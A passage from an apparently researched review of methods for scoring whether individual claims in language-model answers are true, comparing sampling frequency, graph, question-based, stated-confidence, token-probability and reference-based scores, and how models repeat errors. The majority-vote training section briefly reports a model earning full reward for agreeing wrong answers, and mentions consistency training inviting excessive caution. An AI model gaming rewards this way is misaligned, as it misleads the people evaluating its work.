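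The question-based scores had one success, which was in assessing whole essays. When Bouchard and colleagues averaged each essay's claim scores, the question-based variant that measures non-contradiction tracked the essay's accuracy better than any other claim-based score for four of the five models. For Llama 4 Maverick, its correlation with accuracy was 0.48, compared with 0.09 for entailment. A score can apparently help identify inaccurate essays even if it does little to locate the errors in them.

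Based on these results, entailment is the better choice for filtering individual claims because it is about as accurate as the graph scores and takes far less work. Bouchard and colleagues recommend it as the default.

### Can the scores serve as probabilities?

Bouchard and colleagues measured calibration with the expected calibration error. To calculate it, an evaluator groups claims with similar scores and finds the gap between each group's average score and its share of true claims. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size. The table gives the range across the five models.

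| Score | Biographies | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.10–0.15 | 0.14–0.17 |
| Closeness | 0.09–0.21 | 0.12–0.21 |
| Questions, semantic entropy | 0.16–0.23 | 0.19–0.24 |
| Questions, exact match of answers | 0.32–0.44 | 0.28–0.47 |
| PageRank | 0.63–0.78 | 0.67–0.73 |

An error of 0.10 to 0.17 is too large for a reader to treat a score of 0.8 as an 80% chance that a claim is true, but it is much smaller than the gap Liu and Wu found for small models.

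PageRank's errors are very large because its values add up to 1 over the whole graph, so with dozens of nodes each claim gets a score near 0.01. When about 72% of claims are true, the error is about 0.71. PageRank can still rank claims fairly well.

Closeness has the opposite problem, because its scores don't go low enough to indicate strong doubt without rescaling. If one claim appears in every response and the graph has many more claims than responses, even the most isolated claim scores about 0.5. This fits the measured errors, which were smallest for GPT-4o, the model with the most true claims on both datasets. Its error on biographies was 0.09, compared with 0.21 for GPT-4o mini, which had the fewest true claims.

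Bouchard and colleagues also tested whether a cut-off tuned on one dataset works on the other, using claims from Llama 4 Maverick. With entailment, the F1 score for accepting true biography claims was 0.840 with a cut-off tuned on biographies and 0.812 with one tuned on essays. They conclude that cut-offs transfer well, but the transferred entailment cut-off did no better than accepting every biography claim, which would give an F1 of about 0.814 because 68.6% of the claims were true. With closeness, the transferred cut-off did slightly better than accepting every claim, at 0.827. On the essays, even cut-offs tuned on the same data did no better than accepting everything. F1 for true claims is a weak test when most claims are true, and an evaluator who wants to remove false claims should tune the cut-off on labeled examples from the task at hand.

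### Why the studies disagree about graphs and questions

The studies probably got different results on graph scores mainly because each compared them with a different kind of frequency score. Closeness separates many of the claims that tie under Jiang and colleagues' whole votes, but it adds less to averaged probabilities. Bouchard and colleagues left out degree centrality because they considered it equivalent to their entailment score, but the two are equivalent only if the votes are whole. Their comparison therefore doesn't include the score that Jiang and colleagues had beaten. Testing closeness against both kinds of frequency score on the same samples would settle whether this explains the different results.

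The two studies also scored different sets of claims. Jiang and colleagues scored every distinct claim from five responses, including many that appeared only once, and frequency alone gives all of those the same score. Bouchard and colleagues seem to have scored only claims from the original responses, since they report about 16 objective claims per biography for Llama 4 Maverick, fewer than the 22 claims in a typical single response.

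The AUPRC figures also measure different things. Jiang and colleagues measured how well each score found false claims, which were the minority in most of their settings. Bouchard and colleagues' values, mostly between 0.7 and 0.9, appear to measure how well each score found true claims, which were the majority. Entailment had the highest AUPRC in all ten settings, but a score that is better at finding false claims might show little advantage on this measure.

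Differences in models, subjects and judges may explain some of the remaining gap. Jiang and colleagues tested older models and had each one judge its own responses, while Bouchard and colleagues used a small NLI classifier as the judge. Both studies included FActScore biographies, so differences in subject can't explain the whole gap.

For question-based scores, the size of the claims may matter most. Farquhar and colleagues split biographies into larger pieces that could contain several atomic claims, and they got better results, according to Bouchard and colleagues. In Bouchard and colleagues' own tests on biographies, question-based scores ranked whole sentences better than claims for all five models, even though sentences are usually harder to rank. But these tests used two questions per sentence and one per claim, and Bakman and colleagues' results suggest that the extra question alone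 could have helped. A fair test would use several questions per claim and compare the answers with the claim itself.

### A benchmark with exact answers

All of these comparisons rely on labels from people or language models, and those labels contain errors. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) avoids this problem with a benchmark called SALT (Single-answer Atomic Long-form Target). Its six main tasks have long answers that a program can compute exactly: two kinds of matrix calculation, predicting the output of code, logical deduction, translating DNA sequences, and listing certain words from a passage in order. Each answer divides into small units, such as the entries of a matrix, and a unit is correct only if it matches the known answer at the same position. The tasks contain nearly 55,000 units.

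Amit and colleagues tested more than 50 models but no scores based on repeated samples, so SALT provides no evidence about whether frequency, graph or question-based scores work better. They did test token probabilities, which beat stated confidence at both ranking and calibration. Even so, these scores ranked individual units within an answer poorly, with an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7 for many models, so some did no better than guessing. Ranking was better for larger units, such as whole rows of a matrix. Reasoning before answering made models more accurate but generally made their scores worse at separating correct units from incorrect ones.

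The benchmark's distinction between ranking within one answer and ranking across many answers also matters for sampling-based scores. Jiang and colleagues pooled claims from different subjects to calculate AUROC, and Bouchard and colleagues appear to have done the same. Suppose one biography has 18 true claims and 2 false ones, all scoring 0.9, and another has 8 true claims and 12 false ones, all scoring 0.3. The pooled AUROC is 0.77, close to the results for real biographies, even though the scores don't separate true claims from false ones within either biography. Part of a pooled AUROC may therefore reflect how well known the subjects are, so someone who wants to correct a single answer needs the AUROC within answers.

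Amit and colleagues also calculated how much label errors distort AUROC. If a share *e* of labels is wrong at random and the two classes are equally large, a true AUROC of *A* falls by about e(2A − 1) on average. With 10% of labels wrong, an AUROC of 0.80 falls to 0.74, and the difference between two scores' AUROCs shrinks by a fifth. When Bouchard and colleagues had a second model regrade samples of their claims, the two graders disagreed on 8% to 11% of them. Random errors at that rate could not shrink a large advantage for graph scores to 0.002, although errors that favor one kind of score could distort the comparison more.

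SALT would be well suited to testing frequency scoring because every unit has a fixed position, so an evaluator could compare samples by exact match instead of judging entailment. If a sample omits a unit, however, all the later ones shift, so the evaluator would need to align the samples first. The test would show how well repetition indicates correctness when neither the labels nor the votes contain errors. It would cover only calculation and transcription tasks, where mistakes may recur for different reasons than in biographies.

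## Scores that need no repeated samples

Frequency, graph and question-based scores require the model to write more text. Other scores use the original response and at most one further call, or compare the claims with an outside document. They take less compute and use information that repetition doesn't capture.

| Score | What it measures | Model calls after the split | What the evaluator needs |
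|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency, five samples | How often the model repeats the claim | 10 | Text only |
| Stated confidence | The probability that the model reports for the claim | 0 or 1 | Text only |
| Truth probability | The probability that the model gives to "true" when shown the claim | 1 | Token probabilities |
| Token probability | The probability of the words that express the claim | 0 | Token probabilities |
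| Position | How early the claim comes in the answer | 0 | Text only |
| Document entailment | Whether a reference text supports the claim | One small-classifier comparison per claim | A trusted reference text |

### Asking the model about a claim

Stated confidence is the number a model gives when asked how likely a claim is to be true. Mohri and Hashimoto collected it in the same GPT-4 call that split the answer into claims, so it required almost no extra computation. Cherian and colleagues used a separate call, in which they gave the model the original prompt and the list of claims and asked for a probability to three significant figures.

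The model sees the claim, so a true but minor detail such as the botanist's term in Leeds doesn't lose points just because other biographies would leave it out. But seeing the claim may also make the model more likely to accept it. The rating is also generated text, so claims rated 0.9 aren't necessarily true 90% of the time.

Ratings also tend to cluster. Emmenegger and colleagues had GPT-4o rate claims from 0 to 1, and the ratings fell on a small set of values. The researchers therefore added random noise of up to 0.01 in either direction so that a threshold could separate tied claims. Llama 3.3 70B had written the claims, so the ratings reflected GPT-4o's knowledge rather than Llama's uncertainty. The method also treats each rating as the chance that a claim is correct if all the earlier claims in the answer are correct. A mathematical step that follows validly from a wrong one should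 therefore still get a high rating.

Chen and colleagues compared several ways of asking for a rating, using biographies and a 90% target. Their raters also had a reference text. Asking for a number consistently worked better than asking for true or false, and averaging several ratings of the same claim helped with every model. Telling the rater to reason first or highlight evidence didn't reliably help. Averaging adds back some of the computation saved by not sampling, although a rating is usually much shorter than a new biography.

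The probability a model assigns to its answer of "true" or "false" shows how certain it was, which the word alone does not. Cherian and colleagues asked for a single letter, T or F, for each claim and read the probability of the returned letter. Two claims might both get a T, but with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.60. If the model returns F with a probability of 0.90, the claim's truth probability is about 0.10. Asking the same question many times at temperature 1 would produce T in roughly these proportions, so one call replaces many and has no sampling noise. This score measures whether the model judges a claim true when shown it, which can differ from whether the model would produce the claim unaided.

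Truth probability can be used only when the provider reveals token probabilities. Bouchard and colleagues couldn't get them for Llama 4 Maverick through the service they used.

### The claim's wording and its place in the answer

Token probability uses the probabilities that the model gave to the words of the claim as it wrote them. If the wording takes up *L* tokens with probabilities *q*₁ to *q*_L, a common score is their average logarithm:

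token score = (ln q₁ + ln q₂ + … + ln q_L) / L

Another version uses only the least likely token. In either case, the evaluator must first find the tokens that express the claim in the original response, because the extracted claim may use different words.

This score measures the probability of one wording, while frequency across samples estimates the probability of a meaning. Suppose a model gives "died" a probability of 0.5 and divides the rest among phrases with the same meaning, such as "passed away". Every sample would support the claim that the person is dead, but "died" would score no higher than a birth year when the model gives two years equal probability.

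The problem largely disappears when the right answer can be written only one way, as with a matrix entry. That may be partly why Amit and colleagues found that token probabilities beat stated confidence on SALT's calculation and transcription tasks. The evidence is weaker for prose. On Manakul and colleagues' GPT-3 biographies, token probabilities did worse than the best methods that compare a response with other samples.

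Bouchard and colleagues tested token probabilities on whole biographies, scoring each biography by the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The correlation between this score and the share of true claims was 0.56 for GPT-4o mini and 0.47 for GPT-4o, but only 0.03 for each of the two Gemini models. Frequency scores averaged over the claims had correlations of 0.56 to 0.73 for the same four models. The Gemini models reason before answering by default, and Amit and colleagues found that reasoning generally made scores worse at identifying errors, which may explain part of the difference between the GPT and Gemini models. Evaluators should therefore check that token probabilities are informative for a model before relying on them.

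The position score needs no model. It assumes that an answer tends to begin with well-known facts and move on to obscure ones. Mohri and Hashimoto gave the *j*-th of *n* claims a score of *n* − *j*, so the last claim always scores 0 and the one before it scores 1. A single threshold therefore deletes the same number of claims from the end of every answer. A threshold that deletes the last ten claims leaves 15 claims in an answer of 25 but none in an answer of ten.

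They also tried replacing each score with the claim's rank within its answer, divided by the number of claims in that answer. When the score is a claim's position, this deletes the same share of every answer instead of the same number of claims. For the scores in general, using ranks made the amount of deleted text vary less between answers but raised the average.

### Random and perfect scores as bounds

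The share of claims that a filter deletes is hard to interpret without a point of comparison, because some deletion is needed to remove false claims and the rest depends on the score. Mohri and Hashimoto therefore included two extremes. The random score draws each claim's number from a normal distribution, regardless of the claim's content. The oracle score gives true claims 1 and false claims 0. It is useful only for comparison because it requires the truth labels, which would make a filter unnecessary.

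In the earlier example of an answer with 25 claims, 6 of them false, removing every error means deleting 24% of the claims with the oracle and about 89% in a random order. A score that deletes 50% is therefore much closer to perfect than it looks. If 12 of the claims were false, the oracle would have to delete 48%, and 50% would be nearly perfect. This makes retention figures from different models or datasets hard to compare.

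### How frequency compares with the cheaper scores

In tests on biographies, real search queries and mathematics problems, Mohri and Hashimoto found that both frequency and stated confidence gave reasonable trade-offs between correctness and the amount of text kept. They describe the results for frequency as particularly promising and recommend only these two scores for practical use.

The frequency score used stated confidence to break ties, so the comparison shows what five samples add to stated confidence, not how well repetition works alone. That is what someone deciding whether to pay for the samples needs to know. Including the original answer, frequency scoring took 12 GPT-4 calls, and stated confidence alone would take two.

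Cherian and colleagues compared frequency, stated confidence, truth probability and position using their adaptive method, which lets the guaranteed probability of correctness vary. On GPT-3.5's answers to medical questions, frequency and truth probability gave the strongest guarantees. But truth probability kept markedly fewer claims, and deleting more claims can by itself raise the guaranteed probability. The same two scores also gave the strongest guarantees on biographies.

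The comparison by Bouchard and colleagues covers more recent models and avoids this difficulty by using AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. The table compares stated confidence with entailment, their version of frequency scoring, which uses ten samples.

| Model | Biographies: stated confidence | Biographies: frequency | Essays: stated confidence | Essays: frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
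| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

Frequency ranked claims better in all ten settings. Its lead was 0.10 to 0.17 on biographies and 0.04 to 0.09 on the short factual essays. Stated confidence beat the best question-based score for all five models on the essays, but the results on biographies were mixed.

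Stated confidence is the obvious choice when the budget allows no further text from the model. If it allows even one more response, frequency may be better for biographies. Ten samples beat stated confidence there by 0.10 to 0.17 AUROC, and Bouchard and colleagues' tests of sample size suggest that dropping from ten samples to one would lower AUROC by less than that. On the essays, one sample and stated confidence would probably perform similarly.

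Stated confidence was better calibrated than frequency for one of the five models. For GPT-4o's biographies, its expected calibration error was 0.09, compared with 0.15 for frequency. For the other four models, its error ranged from 0.12 to 0.23, and frequency had a lower error each time.

Even the GPT-4o result is less useful than it looks. Bouchard and colleagues also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between a claim's score and its outcome (1 if true, 0 if false), so lower is better. GPT-4o's stated confidence got 0.20, worse than the 0.17 from giving every claim a score of 0.79, the share of its claims that were true. A constant set the same way for each model would also have beaten stated confidence for three of the other models and roughly tied with it for Llama 4 Maverick. Frequency beat the constant for every model except GPT-4o.

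These results may not hold for newer models. Emmenegger and colleagues point to recent work that trains models to predict their own confidence, and a model trained this way could rate its claims much better than GPT-4o does.

### Learning how to combine scores

The scores are wrong in different cases, so a combination can outperform any one of them. Mohri and Hashimoto combine scores very simply, using stated confidence to break ties. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, adding stated confidence to frequency helped a little on average.

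Cherian and colleagues instead learned how much weight to give each of four scores:

combined score = w₁ × frequency + w₂ × stated confidence + w₃ × truth probability + w₄ × position

They chose the weights that let the filter keep the most claims at a given guarantee, rather than those that most accurately predict whether each claim is true. A few false claims with very high scores hardly affect average accuracy, but they can raise the threshold for every answer. Weights chosen to maximize retention should therefore do more to lower those claims' scores.

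The search for the weights repeats four steps:

1. Split the labelled prompts at random into two parts.
2. Score the claims with the current weights and set the threshold on the first part.
3. Count how many claims in the second part survive.
4. Adjust the weights slightly in the direction that increases the count.

Step 4 has two difficulties. The first is that a claim either survives or doesn't, so a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the count unchanged and doesn't show how to improve them. Cherian and colleagues replaced the sharp cut-off with a smooth curve that gives partial credit to claims near the threshold. The second difficulty is that the threshold moves whenever the weights change. They proved that, under mild conditions, this movement can be calculated exactly. The quantile regression that sets the threshold passes through a small number of labelled answers, and small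 changes in the weights don't alter which ones. The threshold therefore depends only on those answers' scores, which change smoothly with the weights. In practice, they used a faster approximation and took 1,000 steps.

On medical questions with a 90% target, the learned combination kept 39% of the claims, compared with 24% for frequency alone. This comparison doesn't separate the benefit of having four scores from the benefit of learning their weights. In a further test that started from an equal mixture of scores, learning the weights still increased retention substantially.

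Learned weights also helped on biographies, where Cherian and colleagues combined only stated confidence, truth probability and position. With a guarantee that allowed up to three false claims, the learned combination kept more claims than an equal mixture did. This makes it attractive for someone who has labelled data but can't draw repeated samples. However, they used frequency for their main biography tests, which they said performed better, and they don't report biography results for a combination that includes it.

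The method needs many labels. In the medical tests, Cherian and colleagues used 1,421 questions to learn the weights and the error levels, and another 2,354 to set the thresholds. The two sets must be separate because weights fitted to particular answers would make the filter look safer on those answers than on new ones.

Weights chosen only to maximize retention under an average guarantee can also harm particular groups. In a simulation that predicted numbers instead of filtering text, an earlier method of this kind sometimes gave narrower prediction ranges, but they very often missed the true value where the data were most variable. Cherian and colleagues avoided this by requiring the guarantee to hold across the range of the data throughout the search for weights.

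### Checking claims against a reference text

All the scores above except document entailment depend on what a model has learned, whether it wrote the claim or only rated it. A trusted reference text provides outside evidence and can expose an error that the model repeats in every sample. Chen and colleagues studied this in retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds relevant documents and gives them to the model before it answers. They compared stated confidence, with the rater reading the reference, to three entailment scores from small classifiers:

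- **Document entailment** compares the claim with the whole reference at once.
- **Average entailment** compares it with each sentence and averages the results, ignoring neutral sentences.
- **Conservative entailment** accepts a claim only if at least one sentence supports it and none contradicts it.

The conservative rule can easily go wrong with long references, because a single sentence mistaken for a contradiction is enough to reject a true claim. For example, a sentence about the botanist's sister, taken out of context, might seem to contradict the botanist's own birth year.

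On biographies, document entailment consistently matched or beat stated confidence, even though the language models rating the claims were many times larger than the entailment classifier. Rater performance improved with size among Llama models, showed no consistent trend among SmolLM2 models and got worse among Qwen3 models. At strict targets, the filter deleted many true claims whichever score it used.

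Chen and colleagues say the document classifier is more than 100 times cheaper to run than gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model they also used as a rater. Their figures for a single 2,000-token call give a factor of 29, which would rise to about 147 with five ratings averaged per claim, as in some of their tests. The two approaches kept at least one claim in a similar share of answers, and a similar share of the filtered answers still contained enough correct information to be useful. When a good reference is available, there is little reason to use a large model to rate each claim.

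The experiments assumed ideal retrieval, in which the reference always contains the information needed to answer the question. A real search can return the wrong page or an incomplete one. The mathematics problems had no natural reference, so gpt-5-nano wrote background knowledge for each, which may contain errors.

Chen and colleagues didn't test frequency scores, so their results don't show how much better a reference is than repeated samples. In Min and colleagues' older test on InstructGPT biographies, the best method with access to Wikipedia found unsupported facts much better than a majority vote among samples did, which suggests that a reference has a large advantage. However, the truth labels also came from Wikipedia, which favors methods that use it, and a majority vote is cruder than a frequency score.

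Someone with a reliable reference should also give it to the model that writes the answer. In Chen and colleagues' tests, this consistently made the original answers more informative and correct. On little-known people, the small Qwen3-4B model with a reference performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. But samples that share a reference may agree because they all copy it, so a claim's frequency would partly reflect what the reference contains, including any mistakes.

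Document entailment also gives a low score to claims that the reference doesn't cover, even true ones, such as the memoir title that Min and colleagues found on the web but not in Wikipedia. Frequency can still provide some evidence about these claims, so an evaluator could check each claim against the reference first and use samples only for those it doesn't cover.

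## False claims that the model repeats

All five sampled responses contain the false claim that the botanist discovered her orchid. This is a self-consistent error, a wrong answer or claim that the model gives in every sample.

Nearly all the evidence about repeated false claims comes from short answers to trivia, science and mathematics questions. It shows what makes models repeat mistakes and which checks can expose them, but not how common these mistakes are among the claims in long text.

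### How often models repeat an error

Tan and colleagues had each model answer a question once with greedy decoding and 15 more times at temperature 0.5. They counted a wrong answer as self-consistent if all 15 samples meant the same as the greedy answer, and as inconsistent otherwise. They treated two answers as meaning the same if each entailed the other.

The sampling temperature affects which errors the model repeats in every sample. In the earlier example, a model gave one birth year a probability of 80%. If that year is wrong, all 15 samples repeat it about 40% of the time at temperature 0.5 but less than 4% of the time at temperature 1. Frequency scoring usually uses temperatures of 0.7 to 1.0, so some errors that repeat at 0.5 would vary between samples at those temperatures. But it also uses fewer samples, which are more likely to agree by chance.

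The researchers counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors on TriviaQA and SciQ (science questions) for nine Qwen2.5 and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. If a model makes 100 errors and repeats 20 of them in every sample, a frequency filter can catch at most 80% of the errors. If a larger model makes only 60 errors but still repeats 20, the limit falls to 67%. None of the models was a reasoning model, so the trend may not hold for current frontier models.

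### Other scores on the same errors

To compare detection methods, Tan and colleagues built two test sets, each with equal numbers of errors and correct answers. The errors were all self-consistent in one set and all inconsistent in the other. The table gives AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ. A hidden-state probe is a small classifier trained on labelled answers to predict errors from a model's internal activations.

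| Score | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Truth probability | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Semantic entropy performs poorly here almost by definition. If the samples for a false answer never vary, their entropy is zero, and no correct answer can have a lower value. AUROC is then at most 0.5, and it falls below that whenever the samples for a correct answer vary. The same limit applies to frequency scores. Token probability also performs poorly, partly by definition, since an answer that recurs 15 times must be probable.

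Truth probability and the probes are more informative because neither depends on how often an answer recurs. Across four models and both datasets, truth probability had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.75 on self-consistent errors, and probes trained on the same dataset had 0.75 to 0.86. These scores can therefore sometimes identify a wrong answer even when the model repeats it in every sample. This is a reason to use a second score to rank claims that all the samples support, as Mohri and Hashimoto did with stated confidence.

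### Reasoning before answering

Tan and colleagues did not determine the causes but suggested misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Asaad Althoubi tested another possible cause, the long chain of reasoning that many models now write before they answer. These models usually also differ from other models in size and training, so Althoubi used Qwen3 models, in which reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the weights. Two models, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, answered every problem eight times with reasoning on and eight times with it off.

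The comparison uses the collision index, the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same problem coincide. If *n* samples are wrong and *nₐ* of them give the particular wrong answer *a*, the index is

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)],

where the sum covers every wrong answer given. If three wrong samples say 12 and two say 15, C = (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (5 × 4) = 0.4. The index is 1 if all the wrong samples agree and 0 if they all differ. The table gives averages for the 32-billion-parameter model.

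| Benchmark | Kind of question | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Mathematics, open answer | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | Mathematics, open answer | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC | Mathematics, open answer | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA Diamond | Science, four options | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | Mixed subjects, ten options | 0.590 | 0.771 |

The index rose with reasoning on all five benchmarks for both models, by a median of 0.13. On MATH-500, the larger model gave 542 different answers without reasoning and 334 with it. On the multiple-choice questions, both modes used the same set of options, but the wrong answers became more concentrated with reasoning.

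Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so the two columns average over different problems. The problems a reasoning model still gets wrong might just be the ones with a tempting wrong answer. Althoubi checked this using only problems on which both modes gave at least two wrong answers. One of the ten comparisons had too few such problems, and the index rose in the other nine by nearly as much as before.

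Majority voting lost little overall. How errors are distributed matters mainly on problems where fewer than half the samples are right, and reasoning cut the average share of these problems from 37% to 14%. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples removed about a quarter of the errors in both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

Unlike voting, scoring must separate right answers from wrong ones, and reasoning made agreement among samples somewhat worse at this. For the smaller model, the AUROC of agreement fell from 0.952 to 0.918 on MATH-500 and from 0.869 to 0.805 on the other benchmarks. It fell similarly for the larger model. Reasoning may therefore make answers more accurate while making the remaining errors harder to find.

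### Agreement on hard questions

The most striking examples of confident agreement on a wrong answer come from difficult questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Kaihua Ding used responses that 53 people had sampled with their own prompts. On 28% of the GPQA Diamond questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for everyone who tried the question. Typically two or three people tried each question, so these errors don't depend on one person's wording. Ding notes that some questions may have faulty answer keys.

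Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples for each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions. Majority voting was less likely than a single sample to give the right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. This happens when the model's most probable answer is wrong. Overall accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because voting helped a lot on some other questions.

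High agreement among a model's samples was a poor guide to whether its answer was correct. On the questions where the samples agreed most, Qwen's most common answer was right 52.5% of the time. Llama's was right 28.6% of the time, which is barely better than guessing among four options and lower than its accuracy on the questions where its samples agreed least.

Token probabilities didn't help choose between answers to the same question either. When a Qwen sample disagreed with the majority, the model typically gave that sample's answer more than 700 million times the probability of the next option. The sample's chain of reasoning had already reached an answer before the model stated it.

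Bahuguna does not explain why agreement between responses failed to expose false claims. Althoubi proposes that reasoning makes a model's errors more alike across responses, so comparing the responses does not reveal them. This can be only part of the explanation, because Bahuguna's two models wrote out their steps but were not specially trained to reason.

### Instruction tuning

Training a base model to follow instructions may make its errors more stable. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 short factual questions. It counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. The base models made 38 to 104 confident errors each, and the tuned versions made 560 to 2,061, a 10- to 35-fold increase.

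The tuned models also gave more confident right answers, so the ratio of their confident errors to the base models' overstates how much less trustworthy a confident answer became. The researchers' counts imply that the share of confident answers that were wrong rose from 3–4% in the base models to 11–26% in the tuned ones. The chat format accounts for part of the increase, but three tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models when given the same plain prompt.

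A model can give an answer high token probability without repeating it, so Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers for each confident error at temperature 0.7. The tuned models kept producing the same false answer in 68.4% of cases, so most of these errors would get high frequency scores.

They also report that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 for base models to 0.51, barely better than chance, for tuned ones. The 0.51 may describe only the confident errors. Bouchard and colleagues obtained 0.72 to 0.79 with frequency scores on biographies written by chat models, and confident errors were a minority of the errors in Huang and colleagues' counts.

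### Which score can see which error

*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) sorts errors by whether the samples agree and whether the model gives the answer's tokens a high probability. The four combinations are drift, entrenched, confabulation and knotted. The table shows which scores should detect each one. A judge here is a language model that assesses whether the answer is true.

| | Samples differ | Samples agree |
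|---|---|---|
| **High token probability** | Drift: frequency or a judge | Entrenched: only a judge with independent training |
| **Low token probability** | Confabulation: frequency, token probability or a judge | Knotted: token probability or a judge |

The claim about the botanist's orchid would be an entrenched error if the model also gave the claim's tokens a high probability. The claims about her birth year, which changed from sample to sample, would be drift or confabulation. Frequency scoring can catch drift and confabulation, but it can't catch either kind of error in the right-hand column.

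Based on the grid, combining frequency with token probability seems to cover three of the four cells. Detecting false claims in the entrenched cell requires information from outside the model, and even a judge fails there if it learned the same misconception.

Chauhan tested the scores on Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using four sets of short questions. One set was 500 unanswerable questions from the SelfAware collection, and the models answered 88% to 93% of them with confident fabrications. On these questions, even the best score of each type had an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.59. For GPT-4o, the AUROC of truth probability fell from 0.675 on TriviaQA to 0.331 on SelfAware, so that score rated fabrications above appropriate responses more often than not.

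Chauhan attributes the near-chance results to cases where a model confidently fabricates the same answer every time. In those cases, its samples and token probabilities don't reveal the error, and a judge lacks the correct answer too. The results are better established than this explanation. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the consistency score behind the grid counted only exact matches and was zero for every response. The grid then placed all of those responses on the side where samples agree, so their placement doesn't show whether the models repeated themselves. Llama provides better evidence, with 62% of its responses in the entrenched cell. The AUROC values are also imprecise because there were only about 36 to 60 acceptable responses per model.

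In another test, most answers about popular subjects fell in the entrenched cell, as Chauhan had predicted. But the percentages appear to include correct answers, which are also likely to be confident and consistent when the subject is famous. The results for obscure subjects suggest that a model asked for an unknown person's occupation may give a common answer, such as "politician", every time.

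Chauhan recommends refusing to answer unanswerable questions before any scoring. A probe of one of Llama's intermediate layers found a weak signal, with an AUROC of 0.63, but a probe of the final layer was no better than chance.

Chauhan also outlines how to apply the grid to long text by measuring consistency and token probability for each claim, but didn't test this extension. An evaluator would have to match claims across paraphrased samples and decide which tokens express each claim.

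### Training a model to agree with itself

Some training methods reward the agreement that frequency scoring measures. In majority-vote training, a model answers a problem many times and is rewarded for each answer that matches the most common one, so the method doesn't require known correct answers. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this drives the probability of the model's most likely answer toward 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

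*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which training makes a wrong answer more probable if it wins the vote, which gives it a larger majority in the next round. The majority answer is also wrong much more often on harder problems. When *From the Inside Out* (2026) tracked Qwen2.5-7B during this kind of training, agreement among its answers rose much faster than during training with true labels, but accuracy did not keep pace.

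*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes an extreme case. After 846 training steps, a small Qwen model reached the correct result in its reasoning on a sugar-solution problem and a wheel problem, but gave 0 as the final answer to both. It earned the full reward because all its samples agreed.

Training that makes a model repeat its claims more consistently makes a frequency score less informative. Suppose a model makes a false claim with probability 0.6. Five samples will all support the claim 8% of the time. If training raises the probability to 0.95, they will all support it 77% of the time. True claims also become more frequent, so in the limit every claim scores 1 and AUROC falls to 0.5.

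The answers themselves may still improve when the most common one is usually right. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) describes when majority-vote rewards can replace verified ones, but notes that researchers have not settled when training without labels works. Developers can also try to prevent wrong majorities. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) lists methods for this, including using tools to check answers before the vote and training a verifier alongside the model.

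In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for a broader kind of consistency training, which would teach a model to give compatible answers to related questions and not to change its facts to suit the user's opinions. They acknowledge that a model could meet this goal by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself, so they recommend combining consistency training with ordinary training for helpfulness and specificity.

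Even this broader consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. In a medical case study, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that models that applied concepts more consistently across related prompts were more vulnerable to clinician-confirmed mistakes, even after accounting for benchmark performance.

The experiments with majority-vote training rewarded models for their final answers to problems, so the effect of this training on claims in biographies is uncertain. If a developer has used such training, an evaluator should retest the scores on labelled examples before trusting an old threshold.

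### Asking a different model

The most direct way to expose a repeated error is to ask a second model that might not share it. In tests by Tan and colleagues, Llama-3.1-70B shared only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors, but other studies have found more overlap.

In an exploratory test on 46 GPQA Diamond questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 15 questions they both got wrong. Given how often each model picked each option, about five matches would be expected by chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched GPT-4.1 on 10 of their 14 shared errors. Claude Opus 4.7 matched it on 6 of 12, which could have been chance.

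These figures aren't directly comparable with the 9.6%, because they leave out questions that only one model got wrong. If GPT-4.1 got about half of the 46 questions wrong, Haiku shared roughly 40% of those errors. That is still far more than 9.6%, but the questions were harder and had only three wrong options each, so models were more likely to give the same wrong answer. A claim in a biography can usually be wrong in more ways, which should reduce accidental matches but not shared misconceptions.

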